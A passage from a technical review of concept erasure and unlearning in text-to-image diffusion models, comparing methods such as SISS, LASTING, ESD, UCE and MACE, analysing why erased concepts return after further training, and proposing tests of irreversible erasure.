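where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ keeps the change within the allowed range. After eight steps it applies SISS's deletion to the altered picture $a+\delta$ instead of to $a$. It then searches again at the next training update, because the model has changed.

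The search works because of its direction. After 200 deletions in one run, 2.5% of photographs returned with LASTING and 5.5% with plain SISS. Altering the photographs at random raised the rate to 24%, and searching for neighbours that the model denoised badly raised it to 37%. Adding the search to FU cut FU's rate from 34% to 4.5%.

LASTING takes 16 minutes per photograph on one graphics card, compared with just over four for SISS, so 300 deletions take about 80 hours. Deleted photographs can also return between requests. In one run, 21 of the 300 returned at some point, though 14 of them had disappeared again by the end. If the developer had published the model while one of those 14 was back, the person who had asked for its deletion would also have had a valid complaint.

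Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 30 images that Webster had identified as memorised. This test is closer to what a user could do because it starts from prompts rather than the deleted picture. They tried two prompts for each image, generated 16 pictures from each prompt, and counted a prompt as safe only if none of the 16 was a memorised copy. After all 30 deletions, 22% of the prompts that had been safe for SISS produced a copy again. The rate was 5.9% for LASTING (three of 51 prompts) and 6.9% for ReTrack (four of 58). ReTrack also ended with more safe prompts overall, 93% compared with LASTING's 88%. These results don't show that LASTING has the advantage over ReTrack on Stable Diffusion that it clearly had on the face model.

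### What builds up when developers erase concepts one by one

Some privacy requests concern a whole concept, as when a public figure wants a generator to stop depicting him at all. As these requests accumulate, the quality of everything else the generator draws declines quickly. In *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) erased ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in sequence, including Brad Pitt, Lionel Messi, Pikachu and bananas, and averaged the results over five random orders. They used a vision-language model to check whether the erased concepts were gone and whether the generator could still draw both closely related and unrelated concepts.

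| Method | Unrelated concepts after 1 erasure | After 5 | After 10 | Related concepts after 10 | Erasure success after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| UCE | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| MACE | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| DUGE | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| LACU | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

ESD, UCE and MACE score well on erasure because the model can hardly draw anything any more. MACE collapses even though its developers designed it to erase up to 100 concepts at a time. Erasing a long list at once is evidently a different task from erasing a short list one item at a time. DUGE, an earlier method for erasing concepts in sequence, keeps the model usable but leaves more of the erased concepts in place.

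LACU, the method that George and colleagues propose, tries to make each change as small as possible. When erasing "apple", it does not send every prompt to a single substitute such as "orange". It redirects "a sliced apple on a wooden cutting board" to "a sliced red fruit on a wooden cutting board", and an Apple logo on a laptop to some other company's logo. A language model suggests the candidates, and LACU picks the one that the generator already treats most like the original prompt. For two prompts $p_a$ and $p_b$, it measures

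$$d(p_a,p_b)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_k,t_k,p_a)-\epsilon_\theta(z_k,t_k,p_b)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

the average difference between the noise predictions for the same $K$ noisy inputs $z_k$. It uses the same distance to find the ten concepts closest to the erased one, and trains the model to go on drawing those as before. A penalty on changes to the weights limits drift. Without the training on neighbours, the score for related concepts after ten erasures fell from 0.74 to 0.39.

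Even LACU performs worse as erasures accumulate. Its erasure success fell from 0.99 after the first concept to 0.90 after the tenth, and its score for related concepts fell from 0.84 to 0.72. George and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed model may need hundreds or thousands of removals, but nobody has tested these methods at that scale. Computation is a smaller obstacle, since each erasure took about an hour on three high-end graphics processors, a tiny fraction of what retraining from scratch would need.

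The two studies suggest that image quality can decline more slowly when requests target photographs than when they target concepts. SISS and LASTING made 300 photographs harder to reproduce with little change in FID, while most concept erasers ruined the model within ten steps. This difference is plausible because a photograph is a much smaller target than a concept, but the studies used different models and measures.

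A developer could avoid some of the accumulation by keeping the original weights private and collecting requests. Each month, it could erase everything requested so far from the original model in one pass and replace the previous release, so no deletion would disturb an earlier one. But the list would keep growing, and images deteriorated badly when UCE was used to erase 500 artists at once. Neither study compares this approach with erasing one request at a time.

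### What could a developer tell a regulator?

The developer in the opening example can truthfully say that it has deleted the woman's photographs from its dataset, and that on a given date the model did not reproduce them in specific tests. An approximate method such as LASTING can support the second statement, but only until the next update, so the developer has to test again after every later deletion. For an open-weight model, it should also test after ordinary fine-tuning.

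A developer that has fully honoured the request cannot repeat the test on the face model, because the test needs the deleted photograph. Keeping a copy for testing would mean still holding the data that the woman asked the developer to erase. She might agree to that for a limited period, but the developer would need to ask her.

No approximate unlearning method can currently support the claim that a person's photographs have stopped influencing the model. A similarity score below 0.7 means only that one procedure failed to recover a picture, and some pictures that passed this test came back later. The claim is well founded only if the developer finds every copy of the photographs and retrains the model without them.

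European law may not require that much. The EDPB's test concerns what someone could get out of the model, not whether a photograph ever affected the weights. If the model never memorised the woman's pictures, deleting the files may be enough. If it did, an average reappearance rate of 3% gives little assurance, because the likelihood has to be insignificant for her in particular, and the developer cannot tell in advance whose photographs will reappear.

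A developer in that position could unlearn the photographs immediately as a stopgap, leave them out of the next full training run, and tell her when that run will take place. It should also warn companies that use the model. The EDPB notes that the GDPR's duty to notify recipients of an erasure may apply between a model's developer and those who deploy it. A developer can notify customers it knows, but it may be unable to reach people who downloaded the weights anonymously.

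## Why do erased concepts come back?

If harmless fine-tuning restores a concept, something of it must have survived the erasure. Researchers have proposed four explanations for what survives and how the new training brings it back. Erasure may leave the weights unstable and close to their original values. The new training may alter the same weights that erasure changed. The model may keep related concepts and rebuild the erased one from them. Or erasure may break the link between a word and an image but leave the model able to generate the image. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the studies that propose them do not test them against one another.

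### Weights that never settle

Training normally ends near a local optimum, a set of weights where any small change increases the loss. Erasure moves the weights away from that point. Yuan and colleagues argue that most methods based on fine-tuning never bring the weights to a new local optimum.

Gradient ascent has no natural end, because the error it raises has no upper limit. Other methods redirect the prediction, and Yuan and colleagues summarise their forget term as

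$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c'_r)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_u)\right\|_2^2 .$$

Here $x_t$ is a noised picture of the unwanted concept, $c_u$ is its prompt and $c'_r$ is a harmless substitute prompt. The model's prediction for $c'_r$ serves as the target. When $t$ is small, the picture is still clearly visible, so the model is trained to denoise an obvious Van Gogh as if the prompt had asked for something else. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting target meaningless and argue that this loss does not converge either.

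The retain term keeps the weights close to their original values so that the model still works. The weights end up near the old optimum without reaching a new one. When someone then trains the model on other pictures, the easiest way to lower the ordinary diffusion loss is to return to the old optimum, where the model could still draw the concept.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on CIFAR-10. They erased one class with SalUn, then trained the model for up to 60,000 steps on the original pictures of the other nine classes. The table gives the highest share of images that a classifier assigned to the erased class during that training.

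| Erased class | After 10,000 erasure steps | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 65% | 19% |
| Car | 75% | 37% |
| Bird | 81% | 54% |
| Deer | 87% | 66% |
| Cat | 92% | 81% |

Longer erasure helped in every case, as expected if the weights need time to settle. Using new pictures of the nine classes instead of the original ones also lowered the figures after 20,000 erasure steps, to 4% for airplanes and 69% for cats. A slide back to the old optimum would explain this, because the original pictures defined that optimum. But there were also five times as many original pictures, which may have contributed to the difference.

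In a larger test, Yuan and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. With SalUn, the highest rate at which the style came back fell from 78% after 1,000 erasure steps to 9% after 5,000. With ESD, it fell only from 100% to 91%.

Non-convergence is a doubtful explanation for ESD's result. ESD trains the edited network to match a target taken from a frozen copy of the original model. The target may be odd, but a network can learn to match it, and an exact match minimizes the loss. A better version of the argument is that later training uses a different loss, so a network that has converged on ESD's objective can still be far from an optimum of the ordinary diffusion loss.

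The evidence on convergence is also partly circular. Yuan and colleagues judged how well an erasure had converged by prompting for Van Gogh after the harmless training and counting images in the replacement style, Abstractionism. Methods with a high count showed less of Van Gogh's style, but this is expected because an image in the replacement style usually doesn't show Van Gogh's. Yuan and colleagues don't report the distances between the weights before erasure, after erasure and after further training, which would show directly whether the weights move back toward their original values.

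### Gradients that reach the erased concept

Suriyakumar and colleagues study a much simpler model, in which they can prove results. A single matrix $W$ replaces the network and predicts the noise $\epsilon$ from the noised image $x_t$. With $\alpha_t$ for the share of the original image's variance that survives at step $t$ (written $\bar\alpha_t$ earlier), the model is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \mathcal{L}_t(W)=\mathbb{E}\left\|Wx_t-\epsilon\right\|_2^2 .$$

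The erased concept is a subspace $\mathcal{C}$, a set of directions in the space of images. The matrix $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in $\mathcal{C}$, and successful erasure means $P_{\mathcal{C}}W=0$. The gradients from the fine-tuning pictures span a second subspace $\mathcal{S}$, with its own matrix $P_{\mathcal{S}}$. Suriyakumar and colleagues measure the overlap between the two subspaces by a quantity called "leakage".

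$$\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})=\lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}}),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. They then state two lower bounds. One concerns the gradient inside the erased subspace, or how hard fine-tuning pushes there. The other concerns $\Delta W$, the resulting change in the weights:

$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t\|_F\ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \|P_{\mathcal{C}}\Delta W\|_F\ge\frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda^{\mathcal{C}}_{\max}+(1-\alpha_t)} .$$

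The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, an overall measure of a matrix's size, and $\lambda^{\mathcal{C}}_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures within $\mathcal{C}$.

If the leakage is 0.01, its square root is 0.1. The gradient bound is then $2\times0.8\times0.1=0.16$ at a noisy step with $\alpha_t=0.36$, and 0.063 at a cleaner step with $\alpha_t=0.9$. If the variance within $\mathcal{C}$ is 0.1, the bound on the weight change is 0.24 at the noisy step and 0.33 at the cleaner one. The cleaner step has a larger bound on the weight change despite its smaller gradient bound because the loss surface is flatter there, so the weights move further before the loss stops falling.

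The lemma behind the second bound supports only half of these values, 0.12 and 0.17, although the comparison between the two steps still holds. The lemma also applies only to a step along the gradient whose length is chosen to lower the loss most, while ordinary fine-tuning takes many much shorter steps.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is "inevitable" whenever the two subspaces overlap at all. The leakage $\gamma$ does not support that conclusion, because a smallest eigenvalue measures only the direction in $\mathcal{S}$ that overlaps least with $\mathcal{C}$. For example, in three dimensions, let $\mathcal{C}$ be an east–west line and $\mathcal{S}$ the horizontal plane containing it. The overlap could not be greater, but the plane also contains the north–south direction, which is at right angles to the line, so $\gamma=0$ and both bounds guarantee only that the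 change is at least zero. The leakage is zero whenever $\mathcal{S}$ has more dimensions than $\mathcal{C}$, which seems likely when a model is trained on varied new pictures after one narrow concept has been erased.

The model does make some change inevitable, though for another reason. If $P_{\mathcal{C}}W=0$, the gradient inside $\mathcal{C}$ follows directly from the loss:

$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t=-2\,P_{\mathcal{C}}\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon x_t^{\top}]=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal{C}} .$$

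When $\mathcal{C}$ is a single direction and $\alpha_t=0.36$, this gradient has size 1.6, ten times the bound. It depends on neither the leakage nor the fine-tuning pictures, because random noise points in every direction, including those in $\mathcal{C}$, where the erased matrix predicts no noise. Training on any pictures therefore corrects the missing noise prediction in $\mathcal{C}$.

However, the matrix relearns how to remove noise along $\mathcal{C}$. If the new images contain nothing in those directions, a fully trained matrix treats everything there as noise, so the images it generates have nothing there either. The weights can therefore change inside the erased subspace without bringing back the erased concept.

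A linear model also has no prompt, so it cannot represent a generator that can draw Van Gogh's style but does not when asked. It captures only the average picture and how pixel values vary together, which is not enough to represent separate concepts. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they do not know whether their analysis extends to nonlinear models.

The idea of conflicting gradients does not need a linear model. For a small fine-tuning step of size $\eta$, the change in the forget loss is approximately

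$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tune}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} .$$

When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so the forget loss rises and the step undoes some of the erasure. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) relies on a similar condition, printed with the opposite sign. Anyone with a real generator's weights can calculate the product. It can be positive, negative or zero, so resurgence is possible but not inevitable.

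### Related concepts that the model keeps

Gao and colleagues suggest that erased concepts return partly because the model retains harmless concepts related to them. Their example is "skin", which a model needs for ordinary portraits but which also makes up much of a nude picture. A model that can still draw skin, bodies and poses has little to relearn before it can draw nudes again.

In one experiment, several methods were used to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the resulting models were then fine-tuned on pictures that FLUX.1 had generated from harmless prompts. After 300 steps, the share of test images with nudity rose from 1% to 18% for SDD, from 17% to 27% for UCE and from 5% to 8% for RECE. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 142 images, in which case UCE's count would have risen from 24 to 38. UCE's resistance to harmless training therefore does not extend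 to every kind of concept.

These results fit Gao and colleagues' explanation but do not rule out others, because there was no comparison with a model that had also lost "skin". Their defence makes related concepts deteriorate when someone trains the model on the erased one, and it does slow relearning. But its training objective also penalises relearning directly, so either part could explain the slowdown.

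Aladawi and colleagues erased "golf ball" with a version of ESD, then fine-tuned the model in ten stages, each on 50 pictures of a different concept. Golf balls returned after the first stage. The researchers then tried a protective step that uses a set of reference concepts. Golf balls returned after the second stage when the references were other sports balls, such as tennis balls and basketballs, but not until the fourth when they were things that look like golf balls, including ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs. Appearance seems to matter more than category, although the experiment tested only one erased object.

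Studies of erasure's side effects also find connections between concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats concepts as a network and measures how erasing one affects the others. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that erasure methods that learn from reference images may also suppress unrelated concepts with a similar shape or pose. If erasing a concept damages its neighbours, repairing them could plausibly help restore it, but neither paper establishes this.

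In Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the three erased animals returned more often than the two erased vehicles. Six of the ten classes are animals, so more similar classes remain after an animal is erased. Yet cars returned less often than birds, even though the model kept trucks, which resemble cars.

The related concepts a model retains explain the return of a broad category better than the return of a particular person. Concepts of skin and poses may be enough to rebuild a nude, but general concepts of eyes, noses and jaws don't specify Brad Pitt's particular combination of features.

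### A broken link from words to pictures

UCE and ESD-x leave most of the network unedited, and the unedited part may still be able to generate Van Gogh's brushwork if it receives the right input.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) looked for such remaining ability without changing any weights. They distinguish methods that steer a model away from a concept from methods that destroy its ability to draw it. They erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried several ways of eliciting each concept. In one, they searched for the text embedding that best evoked it. In another, the original model did the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model did the rest. The table shows how often a classifier then recognised the concept (78% for the original model) and how well each erased model still drew unrelated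 concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched embedding | Picture begun by the original | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 43% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 38% | 71% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 33% | 70% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 1% | 52% |

The two methods that edit only the cross-attention layers, UCE and ESD-x, left the most knowledge of the erased concepts in the model. ESD-u, which edits the rest of the network, left less. Gradient ascent left almost none that these tests could find, but it badly damaged unrelated concepts.

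Both tests help the erased model, because the search learns from pictures of the concept and a half-finished picture already contains part of it. A third test avoided this by adding random noise after every denoising step and keeping the best of several attempts. The concept still appeared in 22% of images for UCE and 31% for ESD-x, compared with 3% for gradient ascent.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing signal inside the network instead. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. By comparing prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", they found features that responded to a concept in the original model but less so after erasure. They then added the original response back while the erased model was generating, without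 changing its weights or prompt.

A detector found the concept in 85% of images for ESD-x, 83% for UCE, 63% for MACE and 52% for ESD-u, averaged over four objects. Adding random features instead had almost no effect on these four methods. The results are exploratory, because each score is the better of two versions of the test, and some images contained only a texture or a part of the object. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the added signal may carry the information needed to draw the concept. The experiment therefore shows that the erased network still responds to the signal, but not that it could produce the picture by itself.

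The quick restoration of erased concepts by Liu and Zhang is also compatible with a broken link.

### Why UCE, ESD and MACE behave differently

UCE leaves the most visual knowledge in place, yet it resists harmless fine-tuning better than the other methods when the concept is a person's name. The two versions of ESD follow the same pattern. In Aladawi and colleagues' ten-stage test, Van Gogh's style returned after the sixth stage with ESD-u but never with ESD-x. Golf balls returned after the first stage with ESD-u and after the fourth with ESD-x. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that the cross-attention layers mattered most for ESD to edit. The amount of knowledge that remains is therefore a poor guide to whether harmless training will bring a concept back, because that also depends on whether the training happens to repair the link between the prompt and that knowledge.

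Aladawi and colleagues suggest that ESD-u fails sooner because ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights that ESD-u edited. But location cannot be the whole explanation, because Suriyakumar and colleagues trained only the cross-attention layers of models edited with UCE, which are the layers that contain the edits, and the score for erased celebrities never exceeded 0.004.

The arithmetic of a cross-attention layer offers a better explanation. Let $W$ be a key or value matrix, and suppose someone fine-tunes the model on a prompt with embedding $c_j$. Training changes $W$ by $-\eta g_jc_j^{\top}$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For an erased name with embedding $c$, the output changes by

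$$\Delta W\,c=-\eta\,(c_j\cdot c)\,g_j .$$

Training affects the erased name only if the name's embedding resembles the training prompt's, so that $c_j\cdot c$ is not close to zero. For the concept to return, the change must also push the name's output back towards its old value. Training on George Takei may well meet the first condition for Brad Pitt, since both are actors' names that appear in similar sentences. But it pushes Pitt's output towards whatever improves pictures of Takei.

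Suppose the original outputs for two celebrities were $u+d_1$ and $u+d_2$, where $u$ is common to all celebrities and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are specific to each one. An erasure that removes mainly $u$ stops both faces from appearing but preserves the difference between the two outputs. Later training on other celebrities puts $u$ back, and both faces return. UCE instead gives both names the same output as a generic word. Putting $u$ back cannot recover $d_1$ or $d_2$, because the edited matrix no longer distinguishes the names.

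If ESD removes something shared in this way, that would explain why training on ten people can bring back a hundred others, and why ESD becomes more fragile as developers use it to erase more concepts. This remains a hypothesis because nobody has measured these outputs before and after fine-tuning.

MACE falls between the two. It relies on modules that suppress attention to a name to erase it, because its closed-form edit does not directly move the name to a broader category. Later training might reverse that suppression without relearning the face, and Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that MACE's reliance on fine-tuning makes it more vulnerable than UCE.

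The same reasoning explains UCE's weaknesses. Nudity does not depend on one word, so a prompt can evoke it through routes that UCE did not edit. Training on pictures of the erased concept also supplies the gradient that harmless pictures lack.

### Do objects return sooner than styles?

After erasure, golf balls come back more easily than Van Gogh's style. Research on style transfer found that a painting's style corresponds to correlations between features across many layers of a network. Aladawi and colleagues argue that the network stores an object in a more concentrated form, so fewer weights have to change before the object returns.

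Shi and colleagues' results give this some support. Adding back a few dozen features restored bicycles in every image for both ESD-x and UCE, but restored Van Gogh's style in only 12% of images for ESD-x and 15% for UCE. His style may involve too many features for a few dozen to restore. Seurat's style, however, returned in 94% and 78% of images, respectively, perhaps because his small dots form a simple, repetitive texture.

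This pattern may not hold in general. In the earlier ten-concept fine-tuning study by George, Dasaraju and colleagues, the detection rate rose more for Van Gogh than for golf balls after erasure with UCE, SalUn and Receler. Only ESD showed the opposite. One object and one painter are too few to establish a rule about objects and styles.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The four explanations lead to different expectations about the same tests:

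| Test | Unsettled weights | Conflicting gradients | Related concepts | Broken text link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the weights go during harmless training? | Back towards the original | Along directions that raise the forget loss | Not necessarily back | Mainly changes that repair the response to the name |
| Do visually distant pictures restore the concept? | Yes, with enough training | Only if the gradients conflict | Very little | Only if they repair the response to the name |
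| Does a never-trained model also gain the concept? | No | No clear prediction | Partly | No |

Researchers could run all three tests on a small captioned dataset, where training from scratch is practical. For example, they could erase cats from one model and train a baseline that never saw cats. They would then fine-tune both for the same number of steps, once on pictures that resemble cats and once on pictures that do not. If the baseline also began to draw cats, it would be using visual features learned from related classes.

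To check for a slide back, let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\theta_u$ the weights after erasure and $\theta_k$ the weights after $k$ steps of harmless training. The quantity to track is

$$\rho_k=\frac{(\theta_k-\theta_u)\cdot(\theta_0-\theta_u)}{\|\theta_k-\theta_u\|\,\|\theta_0-\theta_u\|} .$$

This measure is 1 if training moves the weights straight back towards their original values and near 0 if it moves them in an unrelated direction. A positive value would not prove that this movement brings cats back, so the researchers should also repeat the training with the component towards the original weights removed from every update. If cats still came back, movement towards the original weights could not be the main cause.

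ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which allows a further test on Stable Diffusion. If researchers froze those layers during harmless training, the edited matrices could not recover, and the other weights would have no old optimum to return to because they would start at their original values. If the concept returned anyway, the other layers must have rebuilt it from information they retained or learned to respond to a weakened signal. If it returned only when the cross-attention layers were free to change, researchers could remove the part of each update that points back toward the original weights. This would show whether training can restore the concept in another way.

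## What would count as irreversible erasure, and how can it be tested?

No erasure method can guarantee that a model will never generate a concept again. Anyone with the weights and enough pictures of the concept can teach it to the model as if it were new, in the extreme case by overwriting every weight and training from scratch. An erasure method can only change how much the model's earlier training helps with this relearning.

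Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a harmless cartoon character in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon, first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. The researchers tried its name and 20 descriptions, and the model never drew it. After they trained the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for kitten, which might have helped, but the count was still 85 when the researchers shuffled the name's letters.

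Painters' styles are just as easy to teach. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator almost entirely on photographs, then taught it the styles of 17 painters, using 9 to 50 paintings for each. In a user study, 76% of participants preferred its imitations to those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced when prompted with the painter's name.

If "irreversible" meant that no amount of training could produce the concept, even a model that had never encountered the concept would fail to meet the definition, because it could still be trained to produce it.

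### Comparing the cost of relearning

A more useful standard is that relearning a concept should cost no less than learning it would cost the never-trained baseline. Let $N_{\text{erased}}(q)$ be the number of training steps after which the concept appears in a share $q$ of the erased model's test images, and let $N_{\text{never}}(q)$ be the same number for the baseline. The relative cost is

$$R(q)=\frac{N_{\text{erased}}(q)}{N_{\text{never}}(q)} .$$

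Suppose a developer erases zebras and sets $q$ at 50%. Given pictures of zebras, the never-trained model reaches 50% after 400 steps and the erased model after 80, so $R=0.2$. The erased model learned zebras five times as fast, so it must have kept something useful. If the erased model needed 390 steps after a different erasure method, $R$ would be 0.975, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. Testers can also calculate $R$ using the number of pictures needed instead of steps.

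Research on unlearning already uses similar measures. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes "relearn time", the number of passes through the forgotten data that a model needs to regain its original accuracy on that data. A short relearn time suggests that information survived, but judging whether 80 steps is short requires a baseline. The Anamnesis Index, also in the survey, divides the model's relearn time by that of a retrained model, and counts accuracy as regained once it is within a chosen margin of the original. Other measures, such as relearning convergence delay, record how much a defence slows relearning.

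Creţu and colleagues propose a much stricter aim for open-weight models, that adapting one to produce the unwanted content should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. Their Sprigatito experiment shows that a model can fall short of this even when it has no knowledge of a concept. Removing knowledge can raise $R$ to about 1, but raising it further would require weights that actively hinder learning.

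A developer should also publish $N_{\text{never}}$ itself, because $R=1$ offers little practical protection if the never-trained model learns the concept in a few minutes, as it probably would for most painters' styles.

The comparison also has to start early in training. Ren and colleagues taught the same painters' styles to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had already been trained on an enormous amount of art. Participants rated photographs restyled by the two models about equally. A tester who saw only those final pictures might conclude that Stable Diffusion had learned no more about painting beforehand than a model trained on photographs. Recording the score every few steps would reveal any head start.

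The ratio breaks down when the training pictures do not show the concept, since the never-trained model may then never reach $q$. In that case testers can compare the two models after the same number of steps $k$:

$$G(k)=p_{\text{erased}}(k)-p_{\text{never}}(k),$$

where $p$ is the share of test images that contain the concept. If 1,000 steps on pictures of furniture produced zebras in 12% of the erased model's images and 1% of the baseline's (again, invented figures), the gap of 11 percentage points would be the part of the return that surviving knowledge explains.

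### Where to find a never-trained model

The main obstacle is the compute needed to train the baseline. Ren and colleagues used 11,432 GPU-hours for their photograph-only model, while they give 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A well-funded laboratory could therefore train a baseline, but their model was also worse than Stable Diffusion 1.4 at general pictures, with an FID of 23.6 against 12.5 on a standard set of photographs (lower is better). A fair test needs two models of the same size and quality, whose training data differ only in the erased concept.

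It is also hard to be sure that a baseline has never seen the concept. Ren and colleagues checked 10,000 of their filtered pictures by hand and found some kind of art in 71 of them, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but no paintings. They also replaced the usual CLIP text encoder with one trained only on text, because CLIP was trained on pictures too and might carry visual knowledge of art. A baseline that reuses Stable Diffusion's text encoder may therefore contain some knowledge of the concept.

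Testers can avoid training a separate baseline model by using a character newer than the generator, such as Sprigatito. They teach the character to a copy of the generator, erase it from the copy, and use the untouched original as the never-trained baseline. However, a character learned from 200 pictures in one afternoon may be easier to remove than dogs, which the model learned from a vast number of pictures over its whole training. A method that fails this test is unlikely to be durable, but one that passes still needs testing on concepts from the original training data.

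### What the person training the model has

Tests of further training differ most in the pictures they use. The table takes golf balls as the erased concept.

| Training pictures | Example | Expected of a never-trained model | What it means if golf balls return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Furniture | No golf balls | The model kept nearly everything it needed |
| Related | Tennis balls, eggs | Perhaps something similar | Knowledge survived, unless the baseline does equally well |
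| The concept itself | Golf balls | Learns to draw them | Nothing, unless they return faster than in the baseline |

Each row is harder for a defence than the one above it, because the pictures supply more of the missing information. This is also why a concept's return after training on furniture is the clearest evidence that its erasure was incomplete. A developer cannot assume that a defence that passes the hardest test would pass the others, because different pictures push the weights in different directions. Passing the easiest test is not enough either. Celebrities erased with UCE hardly returned after harmless training, but light fine-tuning by Liu and Zhang restored many of the objects UCE had erased.

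Irreversible erasure protects against deliberate misuse only if the developer has never released the original weights. Anyone can download the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, so erasing content from it is mainly useful for research and for honest users.

The training method also matters, because LoRA's low-rank changes may fail to recover a concept that full fine-tuning would. The choice of components to train can matter too. When Creţu and colleagues trained only the denoising network on Sprigatito's shuffled name, the model learned the character but could not reliably put glasses on it. Training the text encoder as well solved the problem.

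Someone who wants a concept back can try several optimisers and learning rates and keep whichever works fastest. Testers should do the same, separately for each model, so that $N_{\text{erased}}$ and $N_{\text{never}}$ are each the lowest value found. Tuning the settings only on the never-trained model would make the erasure look more durable than it is.

A test should measure recovery both early and late in retraining. Some celebrities that MACE had erased were already recognisable after 20 steps. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes an unlearning method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit images. That is a substantial result, but it doesn't show that the method would resist longer training. A test should continue until the never-trained model has learned the concept or both models' scores have stopped rising.

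### Testing without further training

Fine-tuning tests can miss knowledge that a particular run happens not to recover. They also don't separate what the model kept from what it learned from the new images. Tests that leave the weights unchanged avoid the second problem and take much less compute.

These tests help to show whether a method has destroyed a model's knowledge of a concept or only steered the model away from it. Besides UCE, ESD and gradient ascent, Lu and colleagues tested three methods meant to erase more thoroughly: RECE, STEREO and the task-vector method. RECE and STEREO repeatedly look for inputs that still evoke the concept and erase those too. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept.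 The last row instead gives how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still draw.

| Test | RECE | Task vector | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Automated search for a prompt | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| Search for a text embedding | 58% | 6% | 6% |
| Original model did 5 of 50 denoising steps | 37% | 2% | 3% |
| Original model did 10 of 50 steps | 45% | 6% | 21% |
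| Unrelated concepts | 72% | 60% | 53% |

RECE looks secure when the tester searches only for prompts, but weak when the search is for embeddings. STEREO withstands both searches, but the concept returns in a fifth of images when the original model draws the rough outline. A method that passes one kind of test can therefore fail another, even allowing for the information about the concept that the outline contains.

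In one test, they hid part of a picture of the concept and had each erased model fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures for all seven methods, including gradient ascent. This result is much less informative than those of the other tests because the classifier judged the whole picture, and the visible part may have been enough for it to recognise the concept. The filled-in area is more revealing, because there the task-vector model restored recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, despite its good results in the searches.

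Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *VisualErase* that erased content can still be recovered, without changing the weights, from models that resist searches over text. With their own method, Van Gogh's style did not return in any of the seven recovery tests they ran. None of these tests involved further training, so they do not show that the erasure is irreversible.

### Keeping the erased concepts secret

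A model's altered weights can reveal which concept its developer erased, so keeping the concept secret may not stop people from restoring it. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed this with a program that compares the altered model with the original and works out which words in a long list best account for the differences. The program takes seconds and generates no pictures.

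An identification counted as correct only if it named every erased concept and no others, and the program was not given the number of erased concepts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the program was right every time when UCE had erased up to 20 objects or ESD had erased up to three. When ESD had erased five, it was right 94% of the time. It was almost as accurate on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

The program needs the original weights and a list of words that includes the erased ones. Common objects are easy to list, but a private individual's name is less likely to be on anyone's list. A developer that erases concepts before its first release and never publishes the original weights prevents the comparison.

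Tests should therefore assume that the person training the model knows what to restore. Publishing a list of erased objects would help honest users check their own models, and it would give away little that can't already be learned from the weights. A list of people who asked to be erased is different because it exposes those people. The altered weights may also expose them if the original model is public.

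### Detectors and their thresholds

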